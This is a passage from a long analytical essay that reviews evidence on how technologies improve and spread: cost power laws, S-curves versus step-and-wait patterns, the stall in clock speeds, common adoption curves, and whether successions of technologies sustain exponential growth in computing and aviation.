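2. Draw new costs at random for that component and the others it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law:

c ∝ n^(−1/(γd))

Here n is the number of attempts so far, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. To halve the cost, innovators must multiply the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). If γ is 1, this factor is 2 when each component affects only itself, 8 when each affects three components, and 64 when each affects six. With more connections, a single attempt has to produce low costs for several components at once, which is much less likely. The number of components does not affect the long-run exponent.

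In a real design, some components have more connections than others. A component can improve when an attempt begins with it or with any other component that affects it, so its progress depends mainly on the easiest of these routes. The bottleneck for the whole technology is the component whose easiest route is harder than any other component's.

McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, running each 50,000 times. A design with four equally slow components improved fairly steadily. In a design with a single bottleneck, cost stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply when a rare attempt on the bottleneck succeeded. A long plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a technology is near a limit.

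The model gives cost as a function of attempts, not time. It produces a generalised Moore's law only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If attempts grow at rate g, cost falls at rate g/(γd), so technologies with simpler dependencies improve faster. If innovators make the same number of attempts every year, each halving of cost takes longer than the last, but cost can always fall further.

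Chips fit part of this account. The OECD cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed to keep doubling transistor counts grew nearly twentyfold over half a century. Effort therefore grew about 6 percent a year, while transistor counts, doubling every two years, grew about 41 percent a year. The model could reproduce both figures only if γd were about 0.17. Since d is at least 1, individual components would have to be extremely easy to improve. More plausibly, research effort is a poor measure of the number of attempts, which may have grown much faster as production expanded. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which measure to use.

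They also point out that γ is hard to measure separately, and that the number of connections depends on how finely one divides a design into parts. The model assumes that innovators search at random and learn nothing from previous attempts, but engineers can rule out bad designs in advance. A fair test would compare the dependencies of many technologies with their historical rates, assuming that differences in γ average out.

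Singh and colleagues think their ranking is consistent with the theory, and cite *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) on the role of interactions between components. Software dominates the fastest domains, and programmers deliberately divide it into modules so that they can change one without disturbing the rest. Few interactions may help a technology improve fast, but they are evidently not enough, because the slowest domains include candles and clothes hangers, which have few parts and few interactions between them.

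Greater investment might also explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in estimated rates. They conclude that knowledge from other technologies and from science matters more than effort within the domain. This may be right, but the test is weak. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, the rate depends on how fast attempts grow, not on how many there are, so a large domain with steady activity need not improve faster than a small one. The rates were also estimated from patent citations, and Singh and colleagues' main reason for expecting citations to predict them is that technologies draw on knowledge from other technologies.

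### Does performance follow an S-curve?

The textbook S-curve of performance is most closely associated with Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. A new technology improves slowly while engineers master it, then rapidly once they have solved the early problems and more researchers and money arrive. Eventually improvement slows because the technology approaches a limit or firms move their investment elsewhere. The cause matters to a forecaster because more spending cannot remove a physical limit, while a technology that firms have abandoned might improve again if they returned to it.

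In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this account on 14 technologies in four markets. They defined each technology by its scientific principle, so that the definition did not depend on the shape of its curve, and traced its best performance over time. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, often more than once, rather than following a single S-curve. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, and others never did.

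The 2012 study extended this work to 25 technologies and 804 technology-years. Sood and colleagues recorded the best commercial product in each year, judged by the main feature on which products competed, such as lumens per watt for lamps or pixels per square inch for monitors. They built a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays constant for a random period and then rises by a random amount. The average step was a gain of about 12 percent after a wait of nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps, and about 42 percent after 15 months for magnetic storage.

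Competing technologies can overtake each other more than once. In monitors, liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

Sood and colleagues compared the shapes by withholding the last five years of each series and predicting them with several models. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale for the versions of the models that used only past performance.

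| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No further change | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

Adding information such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies reduced Step And Wait's error to 0.13, compared with about 0.30 for both the exponential and the logistic.

Over these five years, assuming no improvement gave better forecasts than either standard curve. That is good evidence that performance often stands still for years, but much weaker evidence against long-run exponential growth. The performance of the best available product stays flat until a better one is released, so even a technology with a perfectly exponential trend would improve in steps if firms released a better product every few years. Five years is also shorter than the average wait between steps for 11 of the 25 technologies, so many of the forecasts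 probably covered a period with no improvement.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because some studies track single firms or products and others track whole technology domains. Singh and colleagues discuss a well-known study by Clayton Christensen, who found that the flattening of S-curves for individual components was specific to particular firms. Rebecca Henderson similarly found that an apparent limit in optical lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, did not last. Improvement at one firm or in one product can therefore follow an S-curve while the domain as a whole keeps improving.

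Yet the good exponential fits do not rule out levelling off either. If a quantity doubles every year for ten years and then stays constant for another ten, a straight line fitted to its logarithms still has an r² of 0.80. Magee and colleagues treat fits above 0.7 as good in part of their analysis, so a series can meet that threshold despite a decade without growth.

### Why processor clock speeds stalled

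Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, shows how a physical limit can stop an exponential trend. Intel's first Pentium processors ran at 60 to 66 megahertz in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, about a 60-fold increase with a doubling time of roughly two years. At that pace, a processor in 2024 would have run at about 3,000 gigahertz. Intel's fastest desktop processor that year had a maximum speed of 6.2 gigahertz, which it could sustain only briefly and on some of its cores. The doubling time had risen to more than 25 years.

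The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. If engineers halve all the dimensions and the voltage, capacitance falls by half and V² falls to a quarter. They can then double the clock speed, and each transistor still uses only a quarter of the power. It also takes up a quarter of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

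This worked until engineers could no longer reduce the voltage in proportion. At low voltages, transistors leak too much current when they should be off. If voltage stays fixed while dimensions halve and clock speed doubles, each transistor uses as much power as before in a quarter of the area. The chip then produces four times as much heat per square millimetre, which ordinary cooling cannot remove.

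Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially around 2005, but transistors kept shrinking, and the number on each chip continued to grow exponentially. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, so total computing power kept rising for programs that could divide their work between cores. Any statement about the ceiling of "computing" therefore needs to specify a metric.

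### Are plateaus ceilings?

Many plateaus are temporary. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, identifies 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus in 11 series of technological performance. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. With only 11 series, at least 12 of these periods must have followed an earlier one in the same series. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that a forecaster who treated every plateau as a final ceiling would often be wrong.

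The available data probably make lasting stagnation look rarer than it is. A technology leaves a long performance record only if people keep using it and measuring the same thing. If firms abandon a technology after ten years because it reached a limit, there may be too few figures to analyse. The 30 technologies behind the patent equation all have long records, and the survey excludes thousands of small fields because it requires 100 patents per domain. Those fields may include technologies that stalled as well as young ones that will later grow fast.

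The patent equation also cannot identify a technology that has stopped improving. An exponential function is always positive, so even a domain with the lowest possible centrality would get an estimated rate of about 0.7 percent a year before the correction. The equation gives each domain a single rate for all of 1976 to 2015. The survey is therefore useful for comparing rates of improvement but provides almost no evidence about whether improvement levels off.

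Competition can also change which measure manufacturers try to improve. Makers of cathode-ray tubes had competed mainly on resolution, but liquid-crystal monitors offered compactness. Sood and colleagues argue that such a shift can slow progress on the old measure, because manufacturers of the older technology start working on the new one. The old measure then levels off even though it is not near any physical limit, and researchers may stop recording it.

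Physics sets a known limit on some metrics. By the definition of the lumen, no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and a lamp that gives white light must stay well below that. Sood and colleagues estimate that LED efficiency improved by about 13 percent a year. A lamp that started at 100 lumens per watt and improved at that rate would reach the absolute maximum in about 15 years, so its exponential growth must end before then. No one can calculate a similar limit on cost from a definition, because a cheaper material or process can always lower it further, at least until it approaches zero. A forecaster can therefore be confident that efficiency will level off, and roughly where, but for most other measures of performance the record supports only an estimate of the current rate and the expectation that progress will sometimes stall.

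## Does the adoption of technologies follow a common curve?

Adoption, unlike most measures of performance, is capped by the number of potential users. Wagenvoort gives the example of railways, where each new line leaves fewer profitable routes to build.

Whether an energy technology has a fixed ceiling depends on whether one measures its output or its share of world energy use. World energy use has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since about 1960, so the amount of energy that a single source could supply keeps rising, although its maximum share does not.

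### Why adoption speeds up and then slows down

One explanation is that adoption spreads like a contagion. People are more likely to buy a product if others around them own it, so at first the number of new buyers is proportional to the number of owners, which makes growth exponential. As ownership spreads, more of the people an owner might influence already have the product, so growth slows and adoption follows a logistic curve.

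*The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) mentions an explanation based on income, which doesn't require buyers to influence one another. If the price falls steadily and incomes follow a bell curve, a few rich people can afford the product first, then the large middle group, and finally the few poorest. Another explanation is an information cascade, in which early users experiment with rival technologies and later users copy their choice.

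All these mechanisms produce an S-curve, but not necessarily the same one, so theory alone can't establish that all technologies share one curve. Simple contagion gives a symmetric curve, while the income explanation gives a shape that depends on the spread of incomes and the path of prices. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) points out that the standard models explain the slowdown in adoption by saturation, and that earlier studies of diffusion speed ignored improvements to a product while it spreads. Such improvements could raise the curve's ceiling by attracting people who would otherwise never have bought the product.

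### From hybrid corn to cross-country data

The economist Zvi Griliches pioneered the use of S-curves for adoption in a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. For each state, he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed. The states differed in when adoption began, how fast it rose and the level at which it flattened out, and Griliches attributed much of the difference to how profitable the seed was.

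In Fisher and Pry's 1971 model of substitution, a new technology takes over a function from an old one. The new technology's market share rises along an S-shaped logistic curve while the old one's falls along the mirror image. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, illustrates this with data on horse-drawn carriages and cars. Their shares closely followed logistic curves that crossed in about 1915, while the total number of vehicles grew exponentially over the same period.

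Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled historical data on many technologies in many countries. Comin and colleagues found that the logistic curve consistently fails to fit the earliest phase of adoption, when growth is often very fast before settling to a steadier rate.

### Fitting 120 technologies to one curve

In chapter 4 of the 2026 thesis, Wagenvoort, with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer, tested for a common shape in a much larger sample than earlier studies used. They collected 1,362 time series, removed any decline after the peak, and then applied several filters.

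| Requirement | Series remaining |
|---|---|
| At least 10 observations | 958 |
| Growth past 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 |
| At least 5 observations below 35% of the ceiling | 457 |
| Only one series per technology | 155 |
| No erratic data or doubtful ceilings | 121 |
| No near-duplicates | 120 |

The final sample includes canals, flush toilets, vaccines, nuclear weapons, phone subscriptions and the monasteries of twelfth-century Europe. The definition of a technology was deliberately loose, and a few series are odd choices for a study of adoption. One records South Korea's gold reserves, and another records the rotation speed of marine engines, which measures performance.

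Wagenvoort and co-authors removed high-speed rail, satellite launches and lithium-ion batteries from the sample because their growth showed no sign of levelling off. They acknowledge that their model assumes S-curve growth. The sample can therefore show whether technologies that level off do so in a similar way, but not how many level off. A less filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results, but those technologies had also passed 80 percent of their estimated ceilings.

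To describe the shape, Wagenvoort and the co-authors used the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe growth. Its growth rate at level Y is

r = k(1 − (Y/L)^β)

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and β controls the shape. When β is 1, this is the logistic curve. A lower β makes growth slow down earlier. The chapter uses a value of 2/3 for every technology. The table gives the remaining growth rate as a percentage of k.

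| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic (β = 1) | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% |

When β is 2/3, absolute growth is fastest at 46 percent of the ceiling instead of 50 percent. The curve is only mildly lopsided. Going from 50 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 14 percent longer than going from 10 to 50 percent.

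To compare technologies, Wagenvoort and the co-authors rescaled each series in three ways:

1. They divided its level by its own ceiling, so that every technology ends near 1.
2. They shifted its dates so that every curve has the same position in time.
3. They stretched or compressed its timescale so that every curve has the same initial growth rate.

The 120 series then lay close to a single curve, which accounts for 93 percent of the variance according to the chapter and nearly 95 percent according to the thesis's abstract.

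### How strong is the evidence for one shape?

The high percentage is weaker evidence for a common curve than it seems, because rescaling removes most of the differences between technologies before they are compared, and any S-curve fits reasonably well once its ceiling, speed and timing match the data. When Wagenvoort and co-authors fitted other curves to each technology, the logistic fitted about as well as their own curve. Even the worst-fitting alternative, the Gompertz curve, had a median adjusted r² of 0.91.

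Comparing growth rates is a more demanding test than comparing levels. Wagenvoort and co-authors calculated the median growth rate at each stage of adoption and compared it with 1,000 simulated sets of technologies that all followed the curve with β = 2/3. The real medians stayed within the range that covered 95 percent of the simulations, but they were consistently somewhat higher than the typical simulated value once adoption passed 10 percent of the ceiling.

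They also estimated β separately for each technology. The estimates varied enormously, with a median of 1.28 and a mean of 11.6. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of a common shape, because many of the series are short and noisy, and much of the variation could be estimation error. When they simulated technologies that all had a β of 2/3, the estimates also scattered widely, with a median of 0.72 and a mean of 8.6.

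The tests give different answers about which value of β the technologies share. A comparison of all the estimates rejected 2/3 but not 1.28. When estimates above 2.41 were excluded, it rejected 1.28 but not 2/3. The median growth rates matched best when β was about 0.35. Wagenvoort and co-authors call 2/3 a "pragmatic compromise", which they chose partly because it also worked reasonably well in forecasts. The evidence is good for a family of similar curves but much weaker for 2/3 as a universal constant.

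### Is early adoption exponential?

Under the heading "Do technologies grow exponentially?", the chapter's supplement examines the first tenth of each curve. Wagenvoort and co-authors calculated annual growth rates and checked them for a trend over time, which should be absent if growth is exponential. They found no significant trend at the 1 percent level in 89 percent of the 120 technologies and 11 additional energy series.

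Fourteen of the 15 exceptions slowed down, including railways, sewing machines and nuclear weapons. Most of the exceptions disappeared when Wagenvoort and colleagues left out data below 0.5 percent of the ceiling. This agrees with the finding by Comin and colleagues that adoption is unusually fast at first, but it also suggests that this fast phase is brief.

The test can't show that early growth is exactly exponential, though its result is some evidence that an exponential is a useful approximation. On the chapter's curve, the growth rate has fallen by 22 percent by the time adoption reaches a tenth of its ceiling, yet the test detected no slowdown in most of the series. Some of these series had only five observations for this stage.

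### What remains specific to each technology?

The rescaling removes the ceiling, the initial growth rate and the date, which all differ between technologies. Growth rates are especially uneven, with many slow technologies and a few very fast ones. Wagenvoort and co-authors found that the rates roughly follow an exponential distribution with a minimum of about 0.04 a year. The next table gives adoption times calculated from that distribution.

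| Speed of adoption | Initial growth rate, k | Initial doubling time | Time from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than 90% of technologies | 0.07 | 10 years | 89 years |
| Median | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 28 years |
| Faster than 90% of technologies | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 10 years |

Two technologies can therefore have adoption curves of the same shape even if one takes a decade to spread and the other takes most of a century. Someone who knows the shape still has to estimate the ceiling, and early data provide very little information about it.

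Digital technologies stand out less clearly in adoption than in performance. The ten information and communication technologies in the sample had a median growth rate of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

### Do newer technologies spread faster?

In the sample, technologies whose records begin later grow faster at first. The initial growth rate rises by about 1 percent for each year later that the record begins, so it doubles roughly every 70 years. The starting year accounts for 48 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the growth rate. This analysis leaves out the monasteries, which are centuries older than anything else in the sample. The researcher Arnulf Grübler had previously reported the same tendency.

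Wagenvoort et al. warn that the 80 percent requirement may have caused some of this. On the chapter's curve, a technology at 10 percent of its ceiling in 1994 needed an initial growth rate of at least 0.16 to reach 80 percent by 2024. More than a third of the fitted distribution lies below that rate, so technologies that slow could enter the sample only if they began earlier. The requirement excludes almost no nineteenth-century technologies, because even the slow ones have had time to reach 80 percent.

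The trend may still be real. A fairer test would follow all technologies introduced in a given period, including those that spread slowly or failed, and compare how widely each had spread after a fixed number of years.

### Why a pooled curve can have a different shape

Combining many S-curves does not generally produce another S-curve of the same kind. Suppose ten countries adopt a technology along identical logistic curves, each starting five years after the one before and taking 10 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Average adoption across the ten takes about 40 years to cover the same range, and for most of that time it rises in nearly a straight line, by about 2 percentage points a year.

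Pooling growth rates can be just as misleading. At any date, some technologies are still growing exponentially while others are slowing down, so the average growth rate may decline gradually from the beginning even if each technology starts with a nearly constant rate. Random errors make this worse when researchers average the logarithms of growth rates, because an error that lowers a rate changes its logarithm more than an equally large error that raises it.

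Wagenvoort and colleagues simulated 120 technologies that each followed a Bertalanffy-Richards curve, but with different speeds and dates. When they pooled the technologies, the growth rates resembled those of a Gompertz curve, which has no exponential phase. This may help explain why some earlier studies favoured the Gompertz curve and others the logistic. It also means that we cannot reliably infer the adoption curve of one country from a world total, or that of one technology from an average of many.

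### What happens after saturation?

An S-curve ends in a plateau, but real technologies often decline when something better replaces them. Wagenvoort et al. used an automated check that flagged a decline in 306 of the 1,362 original series. Inspection showed that some of these were only fluctuations around the ceiling. The researchers removed the genuine declines because their model does not cover them, so the common curve describes the rise of steamships and telegraphs but not their disappearance.

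When more than two technologies compete, even the rise may not follow an S-curve. Mercure describes a model in which every technology gains market share from weaker rivals and loses it to stronger ones. With only two competitors, the model reduces to Fisher and Pry's logistic substitution. With three, a technology can displace the oldest one for a while and then lose to the newest, so its share peaks far below 100 percent. Horses and cars also competed with electric trams and bicycles, which a chart of only horses and cars leaves out.

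Other technologies stay at their ceiling for decades while owners keep replacing worn-out units. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) models how these replacements affect production. Each year, manufacturers must make enough units to expand the stock and replace those that wear out. If the stock expands quickly compared with the lifetime of a unit, production booms, falls, and then rises again when the units from the boom wear out. If units wear out quickly, production climbs smoothly to a plateau.

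For example, suppose the stock takes 20 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling along a logistic curve. At its fastest, expansion requires new units equal to 5.5 percent of the ceiling each year. If units last 40 years, replacement eventually requires only 2.5 percent a year, so production must fall well below its peak. If they last three years, replacement requires 33 percent a year, and the end of expansion hardly affects production.

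Le Bihan and colleagues apply the model to nuclear power stations and smartphones. New nuclear connections peaked and then fell, but total capacity has changed little since the 1990s. Annual smartphone sales have levelled off. The study measures the speed of adoption relative to the lifetime of the equipment, and by this measure nuclear power spread fast and smartphones slowly. Two cases are a weak test, and political decisions also affected the construction of nuclear plants. But the arithmetic applies to any durable product, so sales can collapse without a similar fall in use.

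The adoption record supports the claim that technologies that have levelled off share a shape, at least roughly, but it contradicts the claim that technologies grow at the same rate. A finite market is the reason to expect each technology to reach a ceiling. The 120 series can't confirm this, because Wagenvoort and co-authors selected them for having a ceiling. Each curve follows a single technology, so none shows whether successors keep an overall trend going. The case of horses and cars comes closest to testing this, since the total number of vehicles kept growing exponentially while cars replaced horses.

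## Can a succession of S-curves add up to lasting exponential growth?

Kurzweil expects engineers to keep information technology growing by switching to a new technology each time the old one levels off, as road transport kept growing when cars replaced horses. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes. When engineers could no longer shrink the tubes without losing the vacuum, they turned to transistors, which work on a different principle. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat chips reached their limit.

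### How the envelope grows

Suppose each technology has a ceiling r times as high as its predecessor's and reaches it T years later. The envelope, which follows the best technology available at any time, then rises by a factor of r every T years. Its doubling time is

T × ln 2 / ln r

If each ceiling is ten times higher and successors arrive every ten years, the envelope doubles about every three years.

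The formula doesn't include the growth rate of the individual technologies. If each one doubles yearly at first, it climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in about six years, then stays almost flat until its successor overtakes it. Faster climbs only make the flat periods longer. A forecaster who measured growth during a climb would therefore overestimate the long-run rate.

The spacing matters much more. The table gives the envelope's doubling time when each ceiling is ten times higher than the last and the first successor takes ten years.

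| Successor | Gaps stay at 10 years | Each gap is half as long again | Each gap is a fifth shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 2nd | 3.0 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 3rd | 3.0 years | 6.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 4th | 3.0 years | 10.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 5th | 3.0 years | 15.2 years | 1.2 years |

If the gaps between successive technologies lengthen, performance still has no final ceiling, but its growth rate keeps falling. If the gaps shrink, growth is superexponential, and infinitely many successors would have to arrive within the first 50 years. That is impossible, so the gaps must eventually stop shrinking.

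The size of each improvement matters too. If successors still arrive every ten years but only double the ceiling, the envelope takes ten years to double instead of three. If no successor arrives, the envelope stays at the last ceiling.

### The theorem of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Technologies can also work together instead of replacing one another. A processor that is twice as fast, running a program that needs half as many steps, finishes a task in a quarter of the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a theorem about this kind of growth. They multiply k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

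f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. Each component initially grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

Up to x = 0, before any component reaches its inflection point, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k. After the last inflection point, at x = kα, f lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Between these dates it is approximately

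exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Growth slows during this middle phase, although Ge and colleagues call it "squared exponential" growth, which sounds like acceleration. The minus sign in the formula makes the implied growth rate, k − x/α, fall steadily until it reaches zero at the last inflection point.

Multiplying quantities adds their growth rates. If each component grows at rate 1 while far below its ceiling and stops growing once saturated, the overall growth rate is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated. The next table shows this for five components whose product initially doubles every year.

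| Saturated components | Components still growing | Doubling time of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 year |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 years |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 1 | 5 years |
| 5 | 0 | No further doubling |

The growth rate falls in distinct steps if the inflection points are far apart and smoothly if they are close together.

The theorem does not show that every succession must slow down, because it assumes a fixed number of components that all grow from the beginning. Under that assumption, a technology that nobody has invented yet would already contribute as much growth as any other. When Ge and colleagues apply their approach to AI, they use a more realistic formula, in which a missing component multiplies performance by 1 and so has no effect.

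Suppose a new component of this kind arrives every ten years and eventually multiplies performance by ten. In the long run, performance then doubles about every three years, as it does along the envelope of replacements. Ge and colleagues agree that a steady supply of breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth, but point out that nothing guarantees one. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether technologies multiply one another's effects. If equal contributions added together instead, even an endless supply would produce only linear growth.

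### Did each new kind of computer restore the trend?

Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. As the writer Kevin Kelly recounts in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, from the calculating machines of about 1900 to modern chips. He found exponential growth through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. At a 2026 conference, he showed a shorter series starting with the first programmable computer in 1939. According to the magazine Worth, instructions per second per dollar had risen 75-quadrillion-fold along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every year and a half on average.

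Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points that fit the curve he wanted. He suggested that a pessimist could draw a declining trend in space exploration by starting with Sputnik and ending with failed missions to Mars. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and that no device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001 on price and performance. His reply is a good answer to the suspicion that progress is an illusion, but it doesn't show that the growth rate stayed the same from one kind of hardware to the next.

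*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) provides a better test. The economist William Nordhaus collected prices and performance for 253 devices and measured their speed relative to a person calculating by hand. He then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing power fell in each decade. The table converts his rates into halving times and adds the hardware in use at the time, based on his dates.

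| Period | Hardware | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical, electromechanical, relays | No significant decline |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | Vacuum tubes, transistors | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Transistors, microprocessors | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 1.1 years |

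A simpler comparison of averages gave gains of around 3 percent a year before the Second World War, which Nordhaus thought was close to the average for the whole economy. The best machines of that time were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He dated the break in the trend to 1944, although the data could not rule out nearby years.

New hardware kept computing improving after 1945, as Kurzweil's argument requires, but not at a constant rate. Growth stayed slow when electromechanical machines replaced mechanical ones, then became much faster with electronics. Progress slowed as microprocessors replaced separate transistors, and Nordhaus could not explain why. It sped up again in the mid-1980s, when microprocessors were already more than a decade old, so a new kind of hardware can't have been the only cause.

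The early data are weak. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine sometimes differed by a factor of three. Errors of that size could hide moderate growth before the war, but not growth at the post-war rate, which would have cut costs more than a thousandfold in 20 years.

### Is growth in computing exponential or faster?

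The break around 1944 conflicts with a common description of the long trend. An investor's blog post, *transcending moores law* (2009), describes innovation in computing as independent of the economy, with no meaningful change during the Depression or the World Wars. A smooth line can fit the whole period, but only if it curves upward.

Béla Nagy and colleagues examined that curvature in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six measures of progress, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. They compared a plain exponential with three alternatives:

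- a hyperbolic curve
- two exponentials joined at a date chosen by the statistical fit
- Kurzweil's double exponential

The plain exponential was rejected, but it was unclear which alternative was best. After a penalty for extra parameters, two joined exponentials scored slightly better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series. The double exponential came a close third.

The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. If growth is hyperbolic, it must break down before the date when it would reach infinity, and the estimates of that date were too uncertain to be useful. If growth consists of two successive exponentials, it could continue at the recent rate, but its rate could also change again at any time. Nagy and colleagues warn that all their curves describe the past and may not predict the future.

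Their results support Kurzweil's claim that progress in information technology sped up over the twentieth century, but they don't favor his explanation, because a single jump around the time of the first electronic computers fits the data about as well as continuous acceleration.

### How much depends on the metric and the starting date?

Nordhaus estimates that computing grew 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, measured in calculations per second. The gain is 7 trillion-fold per inflation-adjusted dollar and 73 trillion-fold per hour of labour, because wages rose faster than prices. Over such a long period, these differences barely affect the average growth rate, which is between 18 and 21 percent a year. Growth was almost flat before 1945 and much faster in most decades since, so computing looks roughly exponential in a series that begins in 1945 but superexponential in one that begins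 in 1850.

The choice of metric has a larger effect on short-term rates. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing power halved about every 1.2 years, while an official American price index for computers and related equipment took almost four years to halve. Part of the reason is that a computer contains more than a processor. In 2005, one Dell computer cost $809, of which only $218 was for the processor. Cases, disk drives and software were probably getting cheaper more slowly than processors.

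Nordhaus also had to join different metrics, since early machines could only add and modern ones run complex software. To check the result, he had a modern computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in his index. Joining the metrics therefore did not create the trend, at least for arithmetic. His data end soon after processor clock speeds stalled, so they cannot show how well later designs made up for the stall.

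The choice of metric can also produce a trend that a simpler measure doesn't show. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) finds that the projectile energy of small arms, from medieval bows to modern rifles, followed no exponential or superexponential trend over ten centuries. The researchers then searched for a formula that combines several characteristics of each weapon into one index, and this index grew superexponentially over 800 years. They derived the index and its growth curve from the same historical record, so the smooth trend is partly a result of the search.

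In The Technium, Kelly similarly describes how engineers and buyers start caring about another measure when progress on one slows. The number of pixels in digital cameras grew exponentially until buyers had enough, and manufacturers then turned to speed and low-light performance. Kelly concludes that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end, but data on a fixed metric cannot test that claim.

### Can research effort keep growing?

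Even a steady succession of S-curves can become more expensive to maintain. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the research needed to keep doubling transistor counts every two years had risen nearly twentyfold. If firms had then cut research back to its original level, doubling would have taken nearly 40 years.

The estimate is consistent with the exponential record, since transistor counts kept doubling, but it shows that elapsed time alone did not produce the trend. Defenders of Kurzweil can reply that effort can also grow, as spending on computers does in his model.

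Hard disks provide some support for this reply. According to Kelly, IBM increased the storage density of its disks by about 25 percent a year until around 1990. After competitors began improving faster, the company set a target of 60 percent and spent more on research. By the late 1990s, density was growing by more than 100 percent a year. Mark Kryder, who was chief technical officer of the disk manufacturer Seagate, guessed that doubling the growth rate would take less than twice as much research money.

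Effort cannot grow faster than the economy forever, though. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. At that rate, the cost would rise about a thousandfold in 30 years, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year would become only 2.4 times as large. A small industry can increase its share of total spending for decades, but eventually it has to find cheaper methods or accept slower growth.

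### Airspeed records

In aviation, one successor technology arrived but the next did not. The table lists some of the official speed records and other notable speeds. The 1939 and 1976 figures come from *Fritz Wendel (GER)* and *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, both records of the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies official speed records. The 1934 figure comes from Air & Space's *The Fastest Man Alive*, and the others come from Kelly.

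| Year | Aircraft | Propulsion | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1947 | Lockheed Shooting Star | Jet | Over 1,000 |
| 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre | Jet | 1,215 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Kelly gives the Wright brothers' speed in 1905 as 60 km/h, which means speeds doubled roughly every nine years until 1939. By then propeller aircraft were improving slowly, and the record had risen only about 6.5 percent in the previous five years. Jets raised it almost fivefold by 1976, as Kurzweil's argument would predict, but the doubling time lengthened to about 17 years.

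The speed record then stopped rising. FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) confirms that the SR-71's 1976 record still stood after 40 years. If the record had kept growing at its average rate from 1939 to 1976, it would have reached about 18,500 km/h by 2016. FAI's list now marks the 1976 record as retired because of rule changes, and the 1939 record as superseded.

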